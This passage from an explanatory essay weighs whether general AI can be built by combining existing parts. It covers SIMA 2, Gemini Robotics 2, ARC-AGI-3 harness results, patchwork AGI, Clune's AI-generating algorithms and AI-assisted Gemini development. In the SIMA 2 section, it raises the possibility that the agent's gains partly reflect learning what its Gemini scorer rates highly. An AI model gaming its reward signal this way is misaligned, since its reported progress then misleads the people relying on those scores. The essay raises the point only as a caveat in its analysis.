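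These human figures count only first attempts, because players learned so quickly that they were no longer beginners after two or three tasks. This makes the starting points comparable but leaves out fast learning, the human advantage that matters most for general intelligence. SIMA 2 can use what is in its short context, but any lasting improvement requires more training.

Learning to play games also made Gemini worse at some other tasks. Compared with the original Flash-Lite, the finished SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower on a programming test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. These are relative losses, so a science score of 50 would fall to about 40. The team calls this a minor regression, which understates the loss in science. Other researchers have found that training only on actions can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation. The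 SIMA team avoided this by mixing Gemini's ordinary training data with the game recordings.

In its *SIMA 2* announcement (2025), Google DeepMind claims that such an agent can "unify the capabilities of many specialized systems". The results support the narrower claim that one agent can play many games nearly as well as experienced people, though it loses some of its abilities outside them.

### Practice without human players

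The SIMA team then had SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without any more human recordings. One Gemini model proposed a task that seemed achievable in the current scene, and the agent attempted it. Another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark. The team trained the next version of the agent on the scored attempts.

SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it passed them all, with a higher average score than people who had played ASKA for hours. However, the Gemini model that supplied the rewards also produced these scores, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning what that model tends to score highly. A separate test is more convincing because its result doesn't depend on the model's scoring. A person gave the trained agent step-by-step instructions for advancing through the game, and it built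 a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 2 had before practising.

The team repeated the process in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved at most test tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had not practised there. This is positive transfer between quite different scenes, but nearly all the tasks involved navigation, and Gemini again did the scoring.

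Genie 3, SIMA 2 and the two Gemini models formed a training process that none of them could have provided alone. But SIMA 2 used Genie 3 only for practice. MuZero uses its own model to test possible actions before choosing one, and SIMA 2 did not use Genie 3 in this way. The system therefore lacked the search that Hassabis wants to combine with world models.

SIMA 2 also still has a short memory and trouble with long tasks. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) set out longer-term aims for research in the game EVE Online, including planning over weeks, months or years and learning continuously from experience.

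### One model to plan and another to move

Flash-Lite can react quickly, but it is generally less capable than Gemini Pro. In one experiment, the SIMA team had Gemini Pro process recent video at intervals and send SIMA 2 its next instruction. Gemini Pro also wrote a summary to use at the next interval, which gave the system a longer memory. Together, the two models followed a diagram to build a campfire.

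DeepMind's robots divide the work in a similar way. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and an action model, Gemini Robotics 2. If someone asks a robot to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, the planner breaks the request into steps. The action model takes each step in words, along with the camera images, and moves the robot's legs, arms and fingers. Many humanoid robots use this two-model design, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026).

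The planner calls the action model as a tool, so a developer can attach it to a different robot without retraining the planner. The two models can also run at the same time, so the robot doesn't have to pause for planning before every movement. But the planner has to recognise when a step has succeeded. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the planner identified the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. It was much worse at judging how far a task had progressed. Given five equal ranges from 0 to 100%, it chose the right one 57.4% of the time, where random guessing would give 20%.

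Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects success rates from DeepMind's own charts:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid | Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo humanoid | Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo humanoid | Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo with five-fingered hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
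| Apollo with five-fingered hands | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo with five-fingered hands | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo with five-fingered hands | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo with grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The plan for changing a light bulb is simple, but at these rates the robot would remove the old bulb and screw in the new one only about 33% of the time. A planner that detected every failure and let the robot try up to three times to screw in the new bulb would raise this to about 68%, assuming the attempts were independent and no bulb broke. Joining the models therefore helps only if the planner detects failures and the action model succeeds often enough to make a retry worthwhile.

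The action models also transfer to new robot bodies. Parada reports that a smaller version, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that this version learns faster and reaches a much higher final success rate than the previous one. People still collect the examples and start the training.

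### Calling AlphaFold

Hassabis suggests that a general model could call AlphaFold whenever it needed a protein's structure. Suppose a biologist asks Gemini whether a mutation is close to where a drug binds to an enzyme. Gemini first has to identify the enzyme and find its sequence, the order of its amino acids. It sends the sequence to AlphaFold, which returns coordinates for the atoms and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. Gemini can then run a short program to measure the distance between the mutation and the drug's binding site. For a known protein, it could skip the prediction and look up the structure in AlphaFold's database, which covers about 200 million proteins.

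Gemini has to recognise that the question depends on protein structure, choose the right sequence and interpret the confidence scores, but it doesn't need knowledge of how proteins fold.

Some errors are easy to catch, such as when the returned chain has the wrong length or the confidence scores near the mutation are low. But if Gemini sends the sequence of a similar enzyme from another species, AlphaFold may return an excellent structure of the wrong protein, with high confidence. AlphaFold can also assign high confidence to an incorrect structure. And some proteins change shape when a drug attaches, so an accurate structure of the protein alone may mislead. Gemini could not detect these errors from the returned file and would need independent evidence, such as a laboratory measurement.

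Lean checks the general model's own work, whereas AlphaFold supplies a prediction that itself needs checking. Adding more tools like AlphaFold lets a system answer more questions, but it also leaves the general model with more answers it cannot check.

### The AI co-scientist

Agents can also check each other's ideas. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a group of Gemini agents that work on a research question. A generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, and a reflection agent reviews them. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs, often by simulating a scientific debate, and the winner of each comparison gains Elo points, as in chess. Another agent combines and rewrites the leading hypotheses, and the cycle repeats.

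A Gemini model decides which hypothesis wins, whereas in chess the rules decide the winner, so a high rating means only that the model tends to pick that hypothesis, which may still be false. Debate can expose a weak argument or a missed paper. But the agents that write, defend and judge the hypotheses all use Gemini, so an error they share could go uncaught in every round.

The study at Imperial College London compared the system's ideas with an experimental result that was not yet public. The researchers had studied how certain pieces of DNA, which can help spread drug resistance, get into many species of bacteria. They had found that the DNA travels in particles that take their tails from different viruses, and that the tails determine which bacteria the particles can enter. The co-scientist proposed the same explanation.

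Critics noted that the same group had published a paper in 2023 on how this DNA takes tails from viruses, and that the co-scientist had access to it. An important part of the answer was therefore already in print. Hassabis's statement that the system "independently arrived at the same hypothesis" could mislead readers into thinking it worked without the group's earlier findings. Combining published facts into the right explanation is still valuable, and is close to what Hassabis wants from a general system, but it is easier than forming the idea before anyone has found the main clue.

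### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the software around a model can matter. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context management. The two runs used different levels of reasoning effort. With both at the maximum, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

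The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's system also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and summarises the record when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with the official harness, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and had to interpret the game again. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

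With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than its best result in the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws the conclusion in its title. But the results for both models suggest that this goes too far:

| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
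| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Changing the model added 49 points with the standard harness and 60 with the other. The comparison is rough because the games differed and OpenAI itself ran the tests on Sol, but it suggests the model mattered more. OpenAI's harness also contains no knowledge of the games and mainly lets the model keep using what it has already worked out.

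ARC Prize still has good reasons to report the standard score. The score compares every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

In a further test, Astra could also write and run code, and it made its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened, a check that the call to AlphaFold lacks. This partly answers the worry that a system with tools will fail when none of them suits the task. A capable model can sometimes build the missing tool, at least in a small world where it can test the tool immediately.

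ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra seems close to this within the games. With OpenAI's harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, and says it was wrong about frontier models. But when it launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike much human work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

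### General ability spread over many agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AGI might first appear in a network of narrower agents, which it calls a "patchwork AGI". The paper defines AGI as a system that can do any task people can routinely do. The network as a whole would meet this definition, though no single agent in it would.

They give the example of a financial report. One agent divides the work among three others and writes the final summary. The second agent finds news and company filings, the third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and the fourth runs code that looks for trends. None of them could produce the report alone. With shared standards for communication, an agent could find others with the skills it needed, or buy those skills in a market. The network might become generally capable slowly, as new agents joined,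 or suddenly, when someone introduced a better way to assign the work.

Much of the argument is economic. Using the most powerful model for every task would be wasteful, so companies will keep building cheaper specialists, and there will be a strong incentive to connect them. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network that included people a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs.

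The financial example is less persuasive than it looks because the four agents could be copies of one model, each with a different tool. If so, a single copy with all four tools might write the report just as well, and the network's new ability would come from how somebody had divided the tools among the agents. A stronger example would need agents that had learned different skills.

Better single models also weaken part of the case. Tomašev and colleagues note that most models could complete only software tasks that take people up to about three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the research organisation METR put the length of task that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time at 16 hours or more. The economic argument still holds, since a cheap specialist can be worth using even when a general model could do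 the same job.

Work that does not divide neatly is harder to share among agents. The co-scientist's hypothesis depended on combining facts from separate papers. If one agent had read about the virus tails and another about the range of bacteria, each might have left out the detail that mattered to the other. A network can pass such details on only if some agent recognises that they matter. The agent that assigns and combines the work may therefore need a good deal of general ability itself.

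### Ability in the model or in the system

Someone who wants a protein structure or a tidy room has little reason to care which part of a system produced it. Morris and colleagues take the same view in their graded definition of AGI. Knowing which part did the work is more useful for predicting how a system will handle an unfamiliar task.

Removing part of a system gives some idea of how much an ability depends on that part. Astra still scored 62.7% on new games without OpenAI's context management, so much of that ability comes from the model. Gemini would lose most of its ability to predict a protein's structure without AlphaFold or its database, because that ability comes mainly from the tool. Tools of this kind help a system only with the tasks they cover, while a better general model may also help with tasks that nobody planned for.

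Astra's result is therefore better evidence that existing techniques are enough than a long list of tools would be. According to OpenAI, the earlier model GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and people could easily have taken this as proof that a technique was missing. A stronger model, using ordinary methods to keep and summarise its own reasoning, then scored close to the maximum. However, we cannot tell from the scores whether OpenAI used a new technique to train Astra.

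The distinction also affects who can test for AGI. A company can test its own model before releasing it, but a network of agents from many companies may have no owner. Each agent could also pass its tests individually. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete together, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form.

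## Whether people can assemble the parts, or machines must learn the assembly

People decided which parts went into DQN, Rainbow, AlphaGo and SIMA 2, and how to join them. A general system might need many more parts than any of these. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, argued that joining them all by hand would be extremely difficult. He wanted more researchers to work on an algorithm that learns the whole design.

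### Clune's case against hand assembly

Clune calls the usual way of working the "manual AI approach". Researchers look for each part that intelligence might require, and someone must later combine the parts into one very complex machine. Most machine learning papers introduce or refine a single part. Clune's incomplete list has nearly 60, including experience replay, attention, planning algorithms and ways to prevent catastrophic forgetting. He asks how many essential parts nobody has invented yet, and notes that researchers rarely mention the work of combining them.

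He expects that work to be hard because the parts can fit together in a huge number of ways. They also interact, so a version of a part that works well with some parts may work badly with others. Debugging would be hard too. Suppose a household robot with 50 learned modules drops a cup. The vision module may have estimated the distance wrongly, or the arm controller may have received a correct estimate in a form absent from its training data. Nobody can find the fault by reading the weights, and replacing one module may cause errors in others that were trained on its old outputs.

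The last difficulty Clune raises is social. Science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, but assembling the parts might take a very large team many years, as the Apollo programme did. In 2019 he thought that even DeepMind and OpenAI mostly ran smaller teams on separate projects.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

If each of n parts can be either in or out of a system, there are 2ⁿ possible systems.

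| Parts | Possible subsets | Pairs of parts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 1,225 |

If each test took an hour on one machine, testing every combination of the 50 parts would take about 130 billion years. Real parts also come in different versions. With three versions of each part, plus the option of leaving it out, the number of combinations rises to about 10³⁰. Rainbow tested only a handful of the 64 possible combinations of its parts.

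But researchers don't need to test every subset. They can start with nothing and keep adding whichever remaining part helps most, which for 50 parts takes at most 50 + 49 + … + 1, or 1,275, tests. This works well when the gains are independent or overlap. It fails when two parts help a lot together but not at all separately, because neither would be added first. Something close to this happened with the Southampton successor to Rainbow, where most additions seemed to help only alongside the larger Impala network. Testing all 1,225 pairs would catch such cases, but catching groups of three that help only together would take another 19,600 tests.

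Training the parts together is a better way to handle their interactions. A network with a million weights has far more possible settings than 50 on-or-off parts, yet training finds good ones because the loss indicates how to adjust each weight slightly. Joint training determined what numbers MuZero's dynamics function passes to its prediction function, so nobody had to work them out by hand. But it could not have determined whether MuZero should have a tree search, because no small change in a weight adds one. Joint training can also create new conflicts, as it did when DeepMind first tried to train one network on ten Atari games.

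The social difficulty has shrunk the most since 2019. Google now puts a large share of its research into one family of models, and in thetranscriptdesk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's leaders, presents Gemini as a unified model. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, says in Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* that teams follow parallel lines of research and then combine what they have learned in the next model. Many of the changes in Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 went back a year or more. This way of working is close to the kind of organisation that Clune thought the manual approach would eventually need.

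Kavukcuoglu also said that the basic methods had changed much less than the problems they solve. His teams still use deep learning, training on broad data, reinforcement learning, and optimisers built on familiar principles. If he is right, people may have to join far fewer than 50 parts, because one large network learns many of the abilities that Clune lists separately. But Kavukcuoglu would not discuss changes to Gemini's architecture, so outsiders cannot count its parts.

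Clune thought the automatic approach was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain and wrote that "either could get there first". He also expected hand-built systems to be better and more useful in the near to middle term. DeepMind's successes since 2019 match that prediction, so they do little to settle which approach will produce general AI first.

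### The bitter lesson

One of Clune's reasons for favouring automation comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from 2019, Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computing power outperform others by a large margin. The computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using massive search, while many researchers had been trying to encode how people understand chess. General methods also prevailed in speech recognition and computer vision. According to Sutton, building in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method with more computing power overtakes it. He says two methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving as computing power grows.

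Clune tells the history of computer vision in more detail. Researchers first tried to write vision programs by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures, and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power for the algorithm to learn the whole system, which worked better and suited more tasks. Later, algorithms that search for network designs beat the best human designs on ImageNet, an image recognition test. Clune expects that learning algorithms, too, will be learned rather than designed by hand.

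The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed with Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than gone away. People designed convolutional networks around the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture, and they labelled the millions of images that the networks learned from. AlphaZero fits both arguments. It learned without human games and became stronger, as Sutton would expect, but people supplied its tree search and network layout.

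Sutton's lesson counts against long lists of specialised parts, but not against combination itself, because AlphaZero combines search and learning, the two general methods he recommends. The lesson also gives little guidance on timing. If a learned part replaces a hand-built one after 15 years, the hand-built part may still have been the right choice until then.

### AI-generating algorithms

Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which starts simple and learns everything that a general system needs. His main argument that this can work is that Darwinian evolution, a very simple process, produced the human mind. But evolution used what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", so its success proves that the approach is possible, not that anyone could obtain enough computation to carry it out.

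He divides the research into three "pillars":

- **Learning the architecture.** An algorithm tries out network designs and keeps those that learn best, as in the search that beat human designs on ImageNet.
- **Learning the learning algorithm.** This is called meta-learning. One kind looks for starting weights from which a network can learn any of a family of tasks in a few steps. Another trains a network with a memory on so many tasks that it learns how to learn, and can then pick up a new task while its weights stay fixed. DeepMind's AdA later worked in this second way.
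- **Generating the environments.** An algorithm invents the practice tasks, their rewards and the order in which the learner meets them.

Work on catastrophic forgetting shows how the second pillar differs from ordinary design. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind wrote a formula by hand to protect important weights. Clune's group instead trained networks in which some neurons can switch learning on or off in other parts of the network, and training determined when they did so. One version learned 600 tasks in a row, all much simpler than Atari games.

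Clune considers the third pillar the hardest and least understood. Self-play produces increasingly strong opponents, but the game stays the same, so no amount of self-play in Go will produce a program that can drive or write poetry. The environments have to change too, and it is unclear what objective to give the algorithm that generates them. Rewarding it for making its learners more intelligent would not help early on. Clune points out that giving IQ tests to bacteria would not have guided evolution towards people, because every bacterium would have scored zero. A measure can also lead away from the goal. Rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each year would not have produced the microwave oven, which came from work on radar.

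DeepMind has since built parts of this third pillar in XLand and in SIMA 2's practice sessions, but people still fixed the physics and controls in XLand and chose the model that evaluated SIMA 2. The largest gains since 2019 came instead from language models trained on text that people had already written. Large ones could learn a new task from a few examples in their input. People designed the network and the loss but did not design this ability as a separate part, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of Clune's two approaches.

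### "Reward is enough"

Two years after his essay, Sutton made a more radical proposal with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup of DeepMind. In *Reward is enough* (2021), they suggest that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A robot that earns reward for keeping a kitchen clean would have to recognise dirty plates, remember where things go and control its hands. Language and social skills would also help, because the robot could use them to persuade the children to make less mess. If they are right, people don't have to build these abilities separately and then combine them, because a single goal forces the agent to develop them together.

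The proposal was a hypothesis, and Silver and colleagues offered no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need, which is a large gap. The DQN scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, even though the game gave it a clear reward. A squirrel does not have to learn to see, climb and store nuts from scratch by trial and error, because evolution has already built much of its brain.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew and colleagues objected to expressing reward as a single number. They also think that maximising one number is a safety risk. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward equal to its speed minus c times the damage it does. Somebody has to choose c in advance, and if the owner later cares more about damage, the robot's learned values are out of date. An agent that tracked speed and damage separately could adjust immediately. Agent57 gives some support to the case for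 separate estimates, since it played Surround far better once separate networks estimated points and novelty.

Some kinds of reward also cannot express certain simple goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proved this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the present situation and action. Two of the four people who wrote *Reward is enough* also worked on that paper. For example, an agent might face two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and have the goal of pressing the same colour in both. If pressing red twice and pressing blue twice both earn the highest possible total, then each button must be a best choice in each room. Pressing red in one room and blue in the other must then earn just as much, although it breaks the rule. Letting the agent remember the first button fixes this, but a person or a learning process must supply the right memory.

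None of this refutes the hypothesis, which is hard to refute because it applies to a sufficiently powerful learner in a sufficiently rich environment. The hypothesis explains why an agent might develop many abilities, but does not identify a learner that would. If that learner needs a technique nobody has invented, the hypothesis in *Reward is enough* could be true even though existing techniques fall short.

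### Built-in and learned structure

Psychologists and DeepMind had earlier debated how much of the structure people should supply. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that human-like learning depends on several ingredients, including an early grasp of how objects and other people behave, and the ability to build new ideas from parts of old ones. Their example was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A person who has learned the game can immediately take up a new goal, such as getting the lowest score possible or finishing as close to 300 points as they can without going over. The DQN would have to be trained again, because the values it learned for its actions are based on the original score.

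Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind replied in *Building machines that learn and think for themselves* (2017). They accepted the list of ingredients, including the need to reason with a model of the world, and added autonomy, by which they meant that an agent should build its own models and learn how to use them with as little hand engineering as possible. Their main reason was that hand-built models are hard to scale. Experts can write down rough laws for falling blocks, but many real situations have no ready-made model to build in.

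Lake and colleagues and Botvinick and colleagues agreed that agents need the ingredients, and Lake and colleagues accepted that these might not be innate. The open question was whether people should build them in or machines should learn them. Two years later, MuZero combined the two approaches. It learned its model of each game, as DeepMind's side had hoped, but people decided that it should have a model and how its search should use it. MuZero would also fail the new-goal test in Frostbite, for nearly the same reason as the DQN. Learning the contents of a part is therefore easier than learning which parts to have, or how to use them for a goal the system wasn't trained on.

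### A learning rule that a machine found

In 2025 DeepMind published a strong test of Clune's second pillar in *Nature*. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, describes a system that discovered its own rule for reinforcement learning.

In the DQN, people wrote the rule that turns experience into a target. In the new system, a second network, called the meta-network, produces the targets. It reads a stretch of an agent's play, including the rewards and the agent's own outputs, and gives new targets for those outputs. The agent has a policy and some extra predictions that start with no fixed meaning. With the smaller terms left out, its loss is

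L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z)

where π is the policy, y and z are the extra predictions, the letters with hats are the meta-network's targets, and D measures the distance between an output and its target. The meta-network decides what y and z should come to represent. They might turn into something like a value function, or into something that no researcher has named.

The system then has to find out whether the targets were any good. It lets the agent learn from them, measures how much reward the changed agent collects, and passes the correction back through the agent's updates to the meta-network. If η is a weight in the meta-network and J is the agent's total reward, the calculation follows the chain rule:

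dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ) × (dθ/dη)

Suppose raising η by 0.1 would make the agent's next update raise one of its weights by 0.02, and each unit increase in that weight adds 50 points. Raising η by 0.1 would then add about 1 point. The researchers did this kind of calculation for many agents playing different games at once.

Disco57, a rule discovered on the 57 Atari games, reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 times the human level on them, better than any hand-made rule in the comparison, including MuZero's. Because the rule may have been fitted to Atari, its results on other games matter more. Unchanged, it beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. It also did well enough for third place in a 2021 competition on the difficult dungeon game NetHack, without special knowledge of the game. A rule discovered on 103 games and 3D tasks was about as good on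 Atari and better on several other tests, whereas rules discovered in simple grid worlds did much worse. Discovery in more varied environments therefore produced a better learning rule, which is consistent with Clune's third pillar.

The search also needed surprisingly little experience. It found the best rule after about 600 million steps per game, roughly the amount used in three ordinary experiments on the full set of games. People have needed many more than three experiments to improve the DQN by hand.

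This is the best evidence so far that machines can take over one part of the assembly that experts used to do. People still designed the agent's network, chose the games, gave the agent an ordinary estimate of action values alongside the new predictions, and trained the meta-network with a hand-made reinforcement learning method. Agents trained with the discovered rule also start from scratch on each game, as DQN did.

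### Language models that rewrite learning algorithms

A meta-network stores its rule in weights that are hard to interpret. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Baidu and several universities, instead used a language model to rewrite the code of reinforcement learning algorithms, so that people can read the result. It divided each algorithm into five components: how it processes observations, sets value targets, measures errors, updates its policy and explores.

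RLDiscover first changes one component at a time, which limits the number of combinations. To choose the next component, it adds each component's average gain so far to a bonus for those it has rarely tried, much as AlphaGo's search favours moves with few visits. It then combines the best versions of the components one by one, keeping a change only if the score does not fall. After that, the language model can change several components together to look for interactions that single changes would miss.

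Short training runs eliminate most of the programs. Each new program trains for 50,000 steps, the better ones train for 200,000, and only five finalists train for a million steps with three random starts. Testing about 230 programs this way took 87 hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 1,330 hours if every program had trained in full. However, an algorithm that starts slowly and finishes well may never get past the first test.

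The search improved all 26 pairs of task and algorithm that the team tried. The median gain was 32% for the DQN and 40% and 84% for two newer algorithms, SAC and PPO. But the starting programs were the team's own, and some were weak. When the team started from good open-source versions of SAC instead, all nine tasks still improved, but by a median of only 2.6%. Five of those tasks show the difference:

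| Simulated robot task | Team's program | After search | Open-source program | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Cheetah run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |
| Walker walk | 680 | 971 | 968 | 973 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,429 | 4,672 | 4,690 |

On four of the nine tasks, the team's program still performed worse after the search than the open-source program did before any search. On those tasks, careful human engineering helped more than the automatic improvements. Some of the largest gains also depended on luck. On a task in which a robot arm picks up an object, the average return rose 141-fold, but the three runs in that average scored about 3, 4 and 2,887.

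Li and colleagues also tested whether dividing the algorithm into parts helped. Across eight pairs of task and algorithm, the full method averaged 0.731 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.704 without the stage that changes one component at a time and 0.687 when the language model had to rewrite the whole program each time. These averages favour working on parts first, but the differences varied from task to task, with a spread 1.3 to 4 times the average gap. If that spread is a standard deviation, none of the differences is statistically significant, because an ordinary significance test on eight pairs would need it to be below about 1.2 times the gap. Li and colleagues call the result only "directional".

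The changes the searches found are mostly familiar. In 16 of 17 tasks with SAC, the best program replaced squared error with a loss that gives less weight to large errors. Statisticians have used such losses for decades, and they probably appeared many times in the language model's training data. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that the DQN sometimes does better with plain squared error, so the best loss depends on the rest of the algorithm, and an automatic search can test the options for each task. Programs that adjusted themselves to the length of training usually worked on other tasks too, while one with fixed step counts did worse on six of eight. RLDiscover is a modest success for the view that existing techniques are enough, because it produced few new parts but combined old ones with less human effort.

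### Gemini's part in building Gemini

The leading companies now use their general models for the same kind of work. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems as increasingly integral to research at these companies, and report that some observers see this as a sign that full automation is on the way. "Recursive self-improvement" refers to a cycle in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps more with the next.

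Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* at the end of November 2026 that this process was behind the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, according to Business Standard. Google had released four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, in about two months. Mint (2026) reports that he also credited self-improvement with the faster pace of development. He added that people would continue to oversee the process.

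Other accounts report a weaker claim. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) reports that he attributed only part of the progress to self-improvement, and did not disclose the size of the effect or the full training process. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he traced much of the improvement to investments and research bets made six or seven months earlier, and denied any great sudden change.

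A few weeks earlier, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) had looked at the question and found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. According to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, the report says AI writes over 75% of Google DeepMind's code, but only 11.9% of code changes in September involved very little human intervention. These figures need careful interpretation. The blogger behind thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* welcomed the report's length and openness but complained that he often could not tell what its scores meant.

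A large share of AI-written code can go with little overall acceleration, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.4. If the remaining time goes into waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, even instant code would raise the factor only to 1.43. The same limit applies to training Google's Gemini. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve improved one calculation used in that training by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%. That calculation must have taken only about a twentieth of the training time,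 so improving it further could not save more than that.

The October finding and the November interview could both be accurate. The report came out before Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and agents may have become much more useful in between. Kavukcuoglu may also mean something wider than faster research. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) describes two activities under the same name. Agents control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and use it to test hypotheses by building and training trial models. Separately, Gemini generates some of its own training data and explores solutions absent from human data, though Kavukcuoglu wants to keep it anchored to human data so that it remains useful to people. This second activity descends from AlphaZero's practice against itself, and could improve a model without speeding up research.

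Release dates don't show which of these readings is right. Playtech reports that in a September podcast, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind cited new Gemini versions released only weeks apart as a sign of acceleration, but a company can release more often simply by dividing the same progress into smaller updates. A test resembling an ablation would be better. Google could give two similar teams the same computing power, let only one use research agents, and compare the models they produce. It could also retrain a smaller Gemini without the changes that agents had proposed and measure how much worse it became. A technical account with such results would make Kavukcuoglu's statement much stronger evidence. Without one, his statement is a laboratory head's claim about his own products, and the October report is the more careful source.

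Even on the generous reading, people still do part of the assembly. Tamindir reports that human researchers set the goals and decide which ideas to build on, while agents run experiments and examine the results. GoogleWatchBlog likewise says that no automatic process yet produces the next Gemini. In Clune's terms, people still choose most of the parts, training determines many of the connections between them, and agents have begun to try some alternatives.

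## Whether all the needed parts are already known

Neither people nor machines can build a general system by combining existing parts if a necessary part has yet to be invented. Researchers who have spent decades on the problem disagree about whether any part is missing, and several have left large companies to pursue approaches based on different answers.

### Prosaic AGI

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people want, described the possibility of "prosaic AGI", a system that can replicate human behaviour but involves no "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. Its developers would still learn many details, such as which network design to use, but they would not discover anything surprising about the nature of thought. Christiano expected them to train it mostly by reinforcement learning.

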